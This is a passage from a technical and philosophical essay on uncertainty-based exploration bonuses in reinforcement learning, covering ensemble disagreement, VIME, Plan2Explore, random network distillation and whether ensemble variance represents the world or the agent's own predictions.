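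Neural networks trained on identical data usually differ because their random starting weights and the random order of their training examples lead them to different solutions. Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate into a part from resampling the data and a part from this randomness in training. On a range of classification tasks, the training part was larger, and an ordinary ensemble captured it. This helps explain why ensembles work so well without resampling. But random starts are not guaranteed to produce the right amount of spread on a new problem, and sometimes they produce almost none. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) measured a variance of about 0.0000001 in an ensemble whose members learned from shared targets, and based their bonus on visit counts instead.

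Systems described as "Bayesian" usually approximate the posterior too. A common approximation treats the network's weights as independent of each other, which they rarely are. Pathak and colleagues tried another, called dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its predictions vary. On Atari games with some randomness added, an agent using dropout explored less well than one using their ensemble. Describing a system as "Bayesian" is therefore not much evidence that its uncertainty estimate is better than an ensemble's.

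### The noisy screen

An agent can earn a bonus without either of these numbers. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's original form of artificial curiosity, published in 1991, the agent predicts what it will see next and receives the size of its prediction error as a reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents with no other reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents' scores rose in most of the games, although they never received the points as a reward, and with enough computation one agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

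Randomness causes trouble, as with the television static described earlier. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the agent collects a squared error of 0.25 every time it looks, however long it has been watching. This is the noisy-TV problem. The games in the study contained too little randomness to show it, so Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the farthest one, and added a television that changed channel at random when the agent pressed a button. With the television, agents learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

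*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces the problem in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells show a predictable pattern, and the other half show 200 random pixels that change on every visit. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 7.07 on the random half, so an agent that follows raw prediction error always has a reason to return to it.

Something that isn't random can also trap the agent this way. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm pushing a bunch of keys. The laws of physics determine where each key ends up, but predicting this is so hard that the robot could keep playing with the keys and ignore everything else on the table.

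Researchers tried other fixes before disagreement became popular. One is to reward only errors that shrink over time. *Curiosity-Critic* uses this fix too, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also traces it to Schmidhuber's early work. Another is to ignore anything the agent cannot influence, which works for a television that is already on but fails if the agent holds the remote control. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) treats both situations as examples of the same mistake, confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

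A bonus for disagreement doesn't have this problem, because the bonus for static fades as the networks come to agree. For the single pixel, it reaches zero when all five networks predict 0.5, as in the last row of the table. Pathak and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s however many examples the system saw, but the bonus for disagreement fell almost to zero for both. A noisy screen can still attract the agent for a while, until the networks have seen enough examples to agree.

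The bonus also has to be computed from the predictions themselves. When Pathak and colleagues rewarded the variance in the networks' errors instead, the agent explored much less well. If one network's prediction is 3 too high and another's is 3 too low, their errors are the same size even though their predictions differ by 6.

### VIME, exploration via disagreement and Plan2Explore

Expected information gain was already driving exploration in neural networks before ensembles took over. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used a network that predicts the agent's next state and stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. Together these make up an approximate posterior. After each move, VIME calculates how far the new observation shifts the posterior, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions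 are identical. The agent's reward is then:

total reward = reward from the environment + η × divergence of the new posterior from the old one

where η is the usual scaling factor for a bonus. The levers show how this relates to the earlier formula. If the agent wins on the new lever, its posterior moves from Beta(2, 2) to Beta(3, 2), and the divergence is 0.158 bits. A loss moves it just as far in the other direction. The average is the expected information gain from the table, so VIME pays out after the event what the formula predicts beforehand.

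Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on tasks where rewards are very rare. In one, a car earns nothing until it escapes from a valley, and in another, a simulated running animal earns nothing until it moves forward five units. Agents that explored by adding random jitter to their movements almost never succeeded, and agents given a bonus for prediction error did little better. VIME reached the goal in most cases, judging by the median of ten runs. It also sped up learning on most tasks with more helpful rewards, though not on the easiest one, where the agent did not need to explore. The researchers also trained a network on points along a curve and then introduced points from outside the range it had seen. The divergence rose sharply, then faded as the network learned to fit the new points.

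VIME divides the divergence by a typical value from recent attempts, so the agent is rewarded for learning more than usual. A bonus on this scale can rank corridors by how much the agent would learn from each, but it can't show how well the agent knows the maze as a whole.

Pathak and colleagues replaced the posterior with an ensemble of five networks, using both random starting weights and resampled data. The agent can calculate the variance of the networks' predictions before it acts, which it can't do with VIME's divergence or with prediction error. It can therefore adjust an action directly toward greater disagreement instead of trying actions to see which ones are rewarded. This made the method fast enough for a real robot arm, which learned to touch the objects in front of it in fewer than 1,000 interactions. It touched objects it had never seen in about 67% of attempts, compared with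 17% for random movement and 1% for a version driven by prediction error. That last version also used a slower method of learning, so not all of the gap is due to the bonus.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which extends this to agents that plan many steps ahead. The agent learns a world model that turns camera images into compact internal states and predicts how those states will change. Five small networks predict the next image in compressed form, and the bonus is the variance of their predictions, multiplied by 10,000 because this helped in some environments. The agent simulates long sequences of actions inside the world model and learns which ones lead to disagreement before trying them in the environment.

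Sekar and colleagues also explained how variance relates to information gain. They fix the noise in each network's prediction at the same size everywhere, so the average entropy of the individual predictions never changes. Maximising the gain then means maximising the spread of the averaged prediction, and variance is a simple stand-in for that spread. As a result, the agent measures only what it has yet to learn about average outcomes. If two levers both pay 5 coins on average but one always pays 5 and the other pays 0 or 10, the agent gets no bonus for finding out which is which.

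Plan2Explore explored 20 simulated control tasks without any reward, then received the rule for scoring each task and learned a solution using only its world model. It scored 564 on average, compared with 489 for exploration based on prediction error, 342 for random exploration and 695 for an agent that had received the task's rewards all along. The gaps varied widely by task. Disagreement is most useful where random movement would never reach the interesting situations. Plan2Explore made a simulated cheetah run with a score of 784, while random exploration scored less than 1 and a version that looked only one step ahead scored 9. On a task that involves turning an object with a finger, however, random exploration beat it by 464 to 271.

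### Developments in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly applied the same numbers to new problems or reduced the computation they need. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained a simulated car with disagreement among eight networks as its only reward. After 500,000 steps in one town, they froze the system and tested it on set routes in a town it had never seen. It completed 73.2% of its drives without a collision or a lane violation, compared with 48.6% when prediction error had driven its exploration and 55.8% when it had received a bonus for failing to imitate a fixed random network, another common measure of novelty. The task was simple for a driving test, because the car had no brake pedal and its images already labelled the road and the other cars.

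Training several full copies of a language model would be very expensive, so *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) attaches several small sets of extra weights to a single model and treats each set as an ensemble member. The method calculates the information gain for each word fragment the model might produce next, and uses it to encourage unusual solutions to problems whose solutions a program can check. It also constrains the extra weights during training, because otherwise the members could become too alike for the estimate to be meaningful.

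*EpicWorldModel* (2026) saves even more by using one model to generate many futures from the same starting point, treating them as an ensemble, and using their disagreement as the bonus. This is riskier because futures sampled from a single model should differ whenever the world is random. A model that had learned everything about television static would still generate varied screens, so the disagreement mixes chance with ignorance unless something else separates them.

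*Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to using a posterior. It uses a type of Bayesian model that has an exact formula for information gain, so the agent can compute its bonus without training extra networks.

*CIG* (2026) corrects an error in adding up bonuses over a whole plan. Suppose an agent plans to pull the new lever twice. Each pull has a gain of 0.158 bits given what the agent knows now, but after the first pull, the second adds only 0.129 bits on average. The true total is therefore 0.288 bits, not the 0.317 bits obtained by adding the two separate gains. *CIG* scores each step given both the agent's past data and the earlier steps of the plan. Without this correction, an agent can overrate plans that repeatedly visit the same unfamiliar place.

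*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that bonuses based on information gain fade to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment, so they should not distract it forever. The guarantee covers only certainty, and an agent with a bad model can be certain and wrong. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) points out that researchers use information-gain and disagreement bonuses in large neural networks without any guarantee on regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start.

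### When maximising the gain is not enough

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) shows that an agent which gains as much information as possible may not choose the most informative experience. The paper describes a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off the machine's display. Play keeps the display running with random digits and colours but reveals nothing about the alarm. The agent can keep listening for the alarm in both modes.

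Inspecting is more informative than playing. The display's digits and colours are random and follow a known rule, so an agent that inspects can generate its own and loses no information by having the display off. If it plays instead, it can never recover the answer that inspection would have given, because however long the alarm stays silent, it may still be due to ring later.

Now suppose the agent starts with a probability of one half that the alarm never rings, one quarter that it rings at the first opportunity, one eighth that it rings at the second, and so on. Its uncertainty is then 2 bits. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately, and listening removes another bit on average. An agent that plays learns nothing at the start, but every silent moment makes it more confident that the alarm will never ring. After ten silent moments, the chance that it still will is about 1 in 1,000. Over unlimited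 time, this agent also gains 2 bits in total. An agent that cares only about the total therefore has no reason to prefer inspection, and some policies that maximise the total never inspect.

This failure occurs only under narrow conditions. Viteri and colleagues also proved that information gain favours inspection if the agent values early information more than late information or plans only a limited number of steps ahead. Most practical agents do one or the other. Total information gain also works if there are only finitely many possibilities and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Their analysis assumes an exact posterior and a perfect choice of actions, so it doesn't show that VIME or Plan2Explore would fail in practice.

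Other bonuses do worse on the same machine. Rewarding the agent for surprising observations makes it choose to play at any discount rate, because the random display remains unpredictable. A bonus for rarely seen observations also makes it choose to play over 64 steps or more.

Small changes to the measure of learning can matter too. In another of their examples, the agent can learn four coin flips at once, or learn three one at a time and never learn the fourth. A bonus that adds up how much each probability changes is 1.875 for the four flips and 3 for the three, so the agent chooses the three and learns less. VIME's divergence is 4 bits for the four flips and 3 bits for the three.

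## Deciding whether the number is about the world or about the agent's own model

The calculation that produces an agent's uncertainty doesn't determine what the resulting number describes. A variance of 0.05 might describe a lever or the agent's prediction about the lever. Machine learning researchers often call such figures "second-order". The term has two meanings, and only one concerns self-knowledge, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the number describes the prediction.

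### Two meanings of "second-order"

In machine learning, second-order uncertainty is a probability distribution over probability distributions. A lever that wins three times in ten has a first-order distribution, with 0.3 for a win and 0.7 for a loss. The posterior Beta(2, 2) is second-order because it spreads probability over the win rates the agent's lever might have. Manchingal's networks produce something related, a set of probability distributions that is wider when the model is less certain.

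Philosophers call a state higher-order when it is about another mental state, as in the earlier example of someone who thinks *I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer*.

A distribution over distributions can be about the world rather than about the agent's own model. *foundations of higher order probability* (2010), a blog post, describes a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads a third of the time and the other two thirds. Someone who repeatedly draws a coin, flips it and puts it back will see heads half the time. Someone who keeps flipping the same coin will see heads either a third or two thirds of the time, and can gradually find out which. If the first flip is heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the coin is the kind that lands heads more often from 1/2 to 2/3. These probabilities form a distribution over distributions, but they are about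 which coin the person is holding.

Pearl makes the point more generally in his 1987 workshop paper *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* He compares an ordinary coin with one from a crooked gambler's basement. Someone forced to bet would treat both as having a 50% chance of heads, but would be less sure of that figure for the gambler's coin. This seems to be an attitude to one's own judgement, which Pearl finds puzzling. If the mind has a sort of thermometer that measures how certain it is of a statement, he asks, how could that thermometer measure the reading of another thermometer?

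Pearl's solution, which he takes from Bruno de Finetti, is to ask what the probability depends on. Suppose the person thinks there is an 80% chance that the gambler's coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. The average probability of heads is 50%, and the variance is 0.002. With the ordinary coin, loading is so improbable that the variance is close to zero. Pearl calls the possible loadings contingencies, and each one is a fact about the coin. A person is unsure of a probability when they have in mind fairly likely contingencies that would change it if they were true.

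Another of his examples is a football fan whose team has a 53% chance of winning. The figure depends on whether the league suspends the star player, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. It ranges from 40% to 70% across the possible combinations, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 7.8 percentage points. The fan then learns that the star will play and hears a forecast that makes a wet pitch more likely. This information raises the estimated chance of winning to about 56% and makes the fan surer of that estimate, as the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points.

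Kyburg (1987) argues in *Higher Order Probabilities* that a joint distribution can always replace a higher-order probability. For the gambler's coin, this means listing the probability of each loading together with heads: 0.40 for a fair coin, 0.06 for a coin loaded toward heads and 0.04 for one loaded toward tails, which add up to a 0.50 probability of heads. The list contains everything the two-level description did, and every entry is about the coin.

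Pearl's argument still gives the thinker some role. He begins by treating "the probability of heads is 0.5" as a report of a mental event, in which someone works out the likelihood and gets 0.5. The amount of uncertainty also depends on which facts the person's model treats as contingencies. If the model included the exact physics of the toss, nearly every prediction would be a certain head or a certain tail, depending on details nobody knows. Confidence in the 50% figure would then disappear, although the coin had not changed. Pearl also has to exclude the consequences of the toss from the contingencies. If a hidden bell rings whenever the coin lands heads, hearing it would change the probability drastically, but people don't become less sure of the 50% when they learn the bell exists.

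This shows that the spread depends partly on how someone built the model, but it doesn't follow that the spread is about the model. A map of a coast is about the coast, even though its level of detail depends on the mapmaker.

### A range of ways the world might be

On the first-order reading, a posterior ranges over ways the world might be, and its variance summarises how wide that range is. For a lever, the possibilities are that it pays out one time in ten, two times in ten and so on, and none of these is about the agent. Similarly, if a rescue team shades the part of a chart where a missing boat could be, the shaded area is large because the team knows little, but it represents the boat's possible locations rather than the team's knowledge.

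This works only if the possibilities are real features of the world, and some people doubt that a lever has a "true" chance of paying. In *"Higher-order" probabilities* (2001), a mailing-list exchange, Kathryn Laskey asks what a higher-order probability refers to. The reply cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought it a fallacy to treat a description of one's own information as a property of the world. Pearl's contingencies largely avoid the problem, because whether someone has loaded a coin is a fact about the coin, regardless of what probabilities are. Neural networks are a harder case, because no single weight in the maze ant's models corresponds to a fact about the maze. A range of weights can represent possible mazes only through the different predictions those weights produce.

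Expected information gain is defined by how far the agent's own probabilities should move, so it seems to describe the agent more directly. But by the symmetry described earlier, it also measures how closely a lever's next outcome is related to its long-run chance of paying, and both are properties of the lever.

The first-order reading can therefore explain the inputs to the calculation, but it has more trouble explaining the output. A lever has a single probability of paying out, and whatever that probability is, nothing about the lever by itself makes a variance of 0.05 right or wrong. A defender can reply that the variance has no content of its own, just as the size of the shaded area adds nothing to what the shading already shows. This reply is good for an agent that uses its whole posterior, but less convincing for MAX, which computes a separate number and passes it to a planner.

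Shea (2021) offers a better example in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to critics of his book of the same name. Place cells are neurons in a rat's brain that respond to particular locations. Suppose that later processing measured how sparse the rat's array of place cells was and relied on this as a guide to how thinly resources were spread through the environment. Sparsity would then be an explicit representation in its own right. Although it would be a feature of the rat's representations, it would represent the environment.

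Ensemble disagreement could work the same way. Although it is a separate number computed from the agent's representations, it could still stand for something about a corridor, such as how much is left to discover in it.

### Shea's argument about reward signals

Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, also gives the most detailed argument that a simple learning signal can be a metarepresentation. The paper discusses midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys that had learned that a light or a sound came about a second before a squirt of juice. When the juice arrived without warning, the neurons fired in a burst. When the light or sound came first, they fired then and did not respond to the juice. When the warning came but the juice did not, their firing dropped below its normal level when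 the juice was due.

This pattern fits a learning rule from computer science:

error = reward received − reward expected

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

If a monkey expects 4 drops of juice and gets 6, the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new expectation is 4.2.

Shea's test for a metarepresentation is whether its correctness condition concerns the content of another representation. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog commentary with the same title as his paper, explains this with a price tag. Someone who points out that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is talking about a representation but not its content, while someone who points out that the price is lower than last week is talking about the content.

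Shea thinks the error signal passes this test because it has two contents, both about the monkey's expectation. The first is a description, that the expected reward differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. The second is an instruction to raise or lower the expectation in proportion to that difference. The monkey's brain can contain such a signal even if the monkey has no concept of expectation. According to the commentary, Shea's conclusion is very hard to resist once the test is compared with the learning rule.

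Shea devotes a section to how someone might deflate a reading like this by explaining the same facts using only contents about the world. Shea discusses Proust and Carruthers on metacognitive feelings in the same section. A critic could try to deflate the reading of the reward signal in at least two ways.

The critic could point out that the learning rule can work without computing an error. Multiplying the old expectation by 0.9 and the reward by 0.1, then adding the results, also gives 4.2, and a system that learned this way would have no error signal to interpret. But Schultz's recordings show a signal that rises and falls with the discrepancy, so the brain does seem to compute the error. In a program, we could check by reading the code.

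The critic could instead accept that the signal exists but say it means *this reward is better than the action usually gives*. Suppose the action gives 6 drops on average, and the monkey expects 4 and gets 5. The error is +1, so the expectation correctly rises toward the true average. But 5 drops is below that average, so on the critic's reading the signal was false even though it improved the expectation. On Shea's reading, the correction helped because the signal was true.

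The critic can fall back on the reading *better than the average of past rewards*, with recent rewards given more weight. This is harder to refute, because under the learning rule the expectation is such an average, apart from the influence of its starting value. The two readings differ on whether the signal is true only if something changes the expectation without changing the past rewards. Suppose the average of past rewards is 4 drops, but damage lowers the stored expectation to 2. The monkey then gets 3 drops, so the error is +1. Raising the expectation is the right correction, which makes the signal true on Shea's reading, but it is false on the critic's because 3 drops is worse than the past average.

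We could not have chosen between these readings from correlations alone. Sebastián and Artiga show why in *Information and Metacognition*, where they criticise the theory that a state represents whatever it correlates with most closely, taking into account both the probability of the state given the thing and the probability of the thing given the state. The visual system processes colour and motion separately, then combines them into a representation of, for example, a moving red object. The object affects this final representation only through the earlier representation of motion, so the final representation is likely to correlate at least as well with the earlier one as with the object. The theory would then imply that seeing a red ball move is a metarepresentation, which is absurd.

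Ensemble disagreement correlates almost perfectly with the models' predictions and much less well with anything in the maze. Here too, the correlations don't show that the number is about the models, because any number computed from their predictions would follow the same pattern, whatever it was about.

### Whether the argument extends to other errors

*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* extends Shea's conclusion to a theory on which the whole brain works by predicting its input and correcting its errors. On this theory the brain has elaborate causal models, whereas the dopamine system needs only a stored value for each action. The paper concludes that an error signal is about the particular prediction that failed, not the model that produced it. If the same is true of ensembles, a large disagreement over one corridor would be about the predictions for that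 corridor, and the agent would still not represent how good its models were overall.

The paper also answers the objection that metarepresentations cannot come before the representations they are about. If error signals make a brain's models accurate, the models seem to depend on those signals. The paper replies that error signals keep a model accurate, but the model gets its content by resembling the structure of the world.

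One of the paper's examples complicates its conclusion. Someone wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes for a sinister figure. The paper gives both the prediction and the error signal the content *there is a sinister figure*, which is about the bedroom. It seems that an error signal can be about the world as well as about a prediction, or that the theory leaves open which it is about.

Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, agrees that prediction errors have content but argues that they are evaluations rather than representations. She objects that Shea's account treats every inaccurate prediction as simply false, although small and large errors call for different responses. She also points out that the brain sends no error signal when a prediction is right, so a signal meant to represent whether predictions are accurate would do so only for the inaccurate ones.

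In her alternative, an evaluation is wrong when it misjudges the size of a discrepancy. If an animal expects a lion but meets an impala, the evaluation is optimistic when it understates the difference, as though the animal had met a young lion, and pessimistic when it overstates the difference, as though the animal had met a rhinoceros.

Shea can answer the first objection, since the content he proposes includes the size of the error. The second objection is weaker for dopamine than for the theory Figdor has in mind, because dopamine neurons fire at a steady background rate even when a prediction is right, and that rate could stand for an error of zero. It does not apply to MAX, which computes a disagreement score even when its models agree. Figdor's account also still makes the signal an assessment of the system's own predictions, so it gives little support to the view that the signal is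 only about the world.

### What would make an ensemble's variance wrong

Unlike an error signal, ensemble variance uses no outside feedback and doesn't indicate which way to correct the predictions. Shea's argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to variance, and we need to ask separately what would make a variance accurate.

On the most literal reading, a variance is accurate if the members' predictions differ by that amount. This reading passes Shea's test because it concerns the content of other representations. But it means the variance can hardly be wrong. For the five divided networks in the earlier example, the formula gives 0.08, and only a bug or hardware fault could produce anything else.

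The dopamine signal also comes from a simple subtraction, so the problem isn't only that the variance is easy to get right. In his 2021 reply, Shea ties content to explanation: accurate representation helps explain why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation helps explain why it fails. When the dopamine signal gives the right discrepancy, the monkey's expectations improve. Suppose the members of an ensemble become near copies of one another after two pulls of a lever. The variance falls to almost zero, and the agent leaves a lever it knows hardly anything about. The variance accurately measured how much the members differ, so that accuracy cannot explain the failure. Only a content that the variance got wrong could explain it.

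A better candidate for what high variance represents is *this prediction is poorly founded*, which is about the agent's own prediction. The variance can be wrong about this in both directions. An ensemble of near-identical networks gives a low variance even for a prediction with almost no support, and networks with different random starting weights might still disagree after plenty of data.

Calling a prediction "poorly founded" could mean that it rests on few data. That describes where the prediction came from rather than its content, so it would not meet Shea's test for metarepresentation. The phrase could also mean that the prediction is likely to be far from the truth. This second meaning does meet the test, because how far off a prediction is depends on its content. A prediction of 0.5, for example, is far off if the lever pays nine times in ten.

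For an exact posterior, this second meaning and the first-order reading give the same number:

expected value of (true chance − predicted chance)² = variance of the posterior

The variance of Beta(2, 2) is 0.05. This describes how widely the lever's possible chances are spread around 0.5. It is also the squared error the agent should expect in its prediction of 0.5, which means the prediction is typically off by about 0.22, the square root of 0.05. No further calculation could show which of these the number is about.

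### Four agents and one lever

Comparing agents can rule out some of the candidates. Imagine a lever that pays three times in four and four agents with ensembles of five networks:

- Agent A has pulled the lever 98 times, and its networks all predict about 0.75.
- Agent B has pulled it twice, winning once, and its networks predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
- Agent C has the same two results as B, but its networks are copies that all predict 0.5.
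- Agent D has the same data as A, but a fault makes all its networks predict 0.5.

The table shows whether each agent's variance would be accurate under four readings. The last two use the square root of the variance, which gives a typical distance rather than a limit. For B, this is 0.28, and B's average prediction of 0.5 is 0.25 from the truth.

| Agent | Variance | How much the networks differ | How little the agent has explored the lever | Roughly how far the lever's true chance lies from a central value | Roughly how far off the agent's prediction is |
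|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 0 | accurate | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| B | 0.08 | accurate | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| C | 0 | accurate | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| D | 0 | accurate | accurate | wrong | wrong |

A and B are in the same world but have different data. If variance were a property of the lever, like its weight, they could not both be right. This shows that the number's accuracy depends on the agent, but not that the number is about the agent. For example, two rescue teams can shade areas of different sizes on a map that both contain the boat. A lever can also be on one agent's left and another's right, and an agent can represent it as *on the left* without representing itself. *Little explored* could likewise depend on the agent's history without representing it.

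C has the same data as B but different networks. Its variance is accurate only on the literal reading, the one that could not explain why an agent would abandon the lever too soon.

Whether the zero variance for lever D is misleading seems to depend on how the agent uses it. If the agent uses variance only to find unexplored levers, the zero does no harm, because the agent has already pulled D 98 times and more data would not fix the fault. If it uses variance to decide how much to bet on its prediction, the zero will lead it to bet confidently on a figure that is badly wrong.

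The last two columns never differ, as the equation suggests, but there is still a reason to prefer one over the other. The statement "the true chance is roughly 0.28 from 0.5" is about the lever. But a planner that receives only the variance does not receive the 0.5, and "roughly 0.28 away" is neither true nor false until something supplies the centre. The obvious candidate is the agent's prediction, and the number then has to refer to that prediction to be correct or incorrect. An agent that uses its whole posterior avoids this problem, because the posterior includes the centre as well as the spread.

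A defender of the first-order reading can reply that MAX's planner does not need a central estimate, because it isn't using the number to predict where the ant will end up. It uses the number only to find where there is a lot to learn, and *much to learn here* is a complete content without such an estimate. That seems the simplest reading of MAX.

Egan might doubt that there is a single right answer. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she accepts that the internal states are real but holds that theorists ascribe content to them for practical purposes. On this view, an engineer repairing a collapsed ensemble could read a variance as *how unreliable this prediction is*, while one studying the ant's route read it as *how unexplored this corridor is*, and neither would have to be mistaken. But Shea thinks that representations are "not posited, they are discovered", and that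 a system can have them even when nobody needs them to explain what it does. He compares this to natural selection among moths in a dark forest, which still occurs even though predators are enough to explain why most of the moths are dark.

In a later paper on inference, Shea places procedural metacognition between reflecting on one's thoughts and merely representing the world, because it affects the result of the thought process it concerns. A disagreement score would come close to procedural metacognition if it changed how the agent treated the predictions that disagreed, such as by giving them less weight. In MAX, the ant explores a corridor because of the score, and the predictions change only when the models retrain on what it finds there.

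## Finding which part of the system uses the number

The part of a program that computes an uncertainty estimate may not be the part that chooses what to do. On many theories of representation, this matters because a state represents something only for a system that it guides.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which the content of a state depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the importance of use with monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. On this theory, the leopard alarm means what it does because running into a tree helps a monkey survive when there is a leopard. A call that no monkey ever responded to would have no such meaning,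 even if it always coincided with leopards and a biologist could use it to find them.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies a similar standard to language models. For Harding, a pattern of activity inside a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the network uses that information in its task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last requirement but keeps close counterparts of the other two.

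Ensemble disagreement often carries information about what an agent has yet to learn. The agent's design determines whether any part of the agent uses that information.

### A bonus paid only in training

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a bonus that needs only two networks. The target network has fixed random weights, and the predictor network is trained to reproduce the target's output on whatever the agent sees. The bonus is the predictor's error, which is small in a familiar room, where the predictor has been trained a lot, and larger in a new one. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, an agent with the bonus averaged 8,152 points. The same learning method averaged 2,497 without it, and human players average 4,753.

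The training algorithm adds the bonus to the game's points and adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The policy doesn't receive the bonus, and it would run just as well if someone deleted both networks. Similarly, a dog handler might tally how often a dog enters each room and give it bigger treats for entering the neglected ones. The dog may end up searching every room, but only the handler has the tally.

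Once the agent has collected all the points it can reliably get, it often jumps back and forth over a moving skull or steps on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are rare in its experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the bonus high. But a copy with fixed weights would keep jumping over the skull however familiar the skull became. The agent can therefore seem drawn to what it doesn't know even when the bonus no longer affects its actions.

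*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) separates the number even further from the finished agent. Its search runs a group of simulated players, 32 in some experiments, which act at random for short stretches. When a player dies, the program restarts it from the position of the survivor with the most points, using uncertainty to break ties. A policy then learns from the recorded paths, starting near the end of each and working backwards. Uncertainty helps select the paths but plays no part in the policy's choices.

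A designer can also give the policy the number directly. In *Never Give Up*, by Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), the network receives the most recent bonus as an input, along with a setting for how strongly to explore. But this bonus is a doubtful measure of ignorance because it depends largely on a memory that the program empties at the start of each game. A room the agent has visited thousands of times can therefore earn a bonus again.

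Some agents receive one measure of uncertainty but not another. Shih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation*, trained an agent to command a fleet of spaceships on a partly hidden map. Its policy receives a map showing the probability that each tile scores points. The training reward includes a bonus for reducing the uncertainty in those probabilities, but the policy doesn't receive that bonus as an input. The probabilities it does receive are estimates about the tiles, though the policy could still learn to treat a tile at 0.5 as worth testing.

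### A planner that scores imagined futures

A traditional planner uses the number when it chooses an action. It simulates many sequences of actions, adds up the ensemble's disagreement along each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. If new data bring the networks into agreement about a corridor, the planner's next choice can change, whereas a policy trained on a bonus would need more training before its choices changed.

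Many systems fall between these two designs. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the new search at every step with a policy trained on imagined futures and updated from time to time, an approach it also attributes to MAX. Plan2Explore also trains its exploration policy on imagined futures. While learning continues, disagreement affects such an agent's actions only after the policy is updated. Once learning stops, the policy is in the same position as one trained by random network distillation.

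*CIG* computes an elaborate number, the conditional information gain, that does not reach the policy. The calculation discounts what the agent would already have learned from the previous steps of a plan. To find the discount, the method simulates 15-step paths and records how far each network's prediction departs from the ensemble's average at every step. If the same networks depart in the same way at two steps, observing the first outcome should settle much of the disagreement about the second.

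Suppose that each of two steps has a disagreement of 1 and the method's allowance for noise is 0.1. The first step scores 1.1. The second scores 1.1 − 1²/1.1, or about 0.19, if the networks depart from the average in exactly the same way as at the first step, and 1.1 if the departures are unrelated. The reward is the logarithm of the score.

In a grid world made of connected rooms, this reward led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore's, although both methods used the same ensemble. But in one maze with obstructed doors, rewarding an agent for visiting varied states led to about twice as many successes as this reward did.

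The calculation accounts for what the agent would already have learned before reaching a later step. No network retrains during the calculation, and no part of the program stores the agent's future beliefs, which is a reason to doubt that this is self-knowledge. The scores only train the policy, which then acts without them.

### One choice between two levers

The remaining designs are easier to compare on a single choice. In this example, the new lever has the same posterior as in the earlier examples, Beta(2, 2), with an estimate of 0.5. The old lever has now won 54 of its 98 pulls, so its posterior is Beta(55, 45) and its estimate is 0.55. An agent that always pulled the lever with the higher estimate would pull the old one.

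An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a measure of uncertainty to each estimate and picks the option with the highest total. If the measure is the posterior's standard deviation, the old lever scores 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 and the new one scores 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72, so the agent pulls the new lever. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier algorithms that add β/√*N* instead, where *N* counts past visits and β sets the strength of the bonus. With β at 0.5, the old lever scores about 0.60 and the new one about 0.85.

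Here the number affects the choice, but the total doesn't show how much of it came from the estimate and how much from the uncertainty. A lever that the agent knew to pay 72% of the time would also score 0.72, so any part of the agent that receives only the totals would treat a good lever and an unfamiliar one alike.

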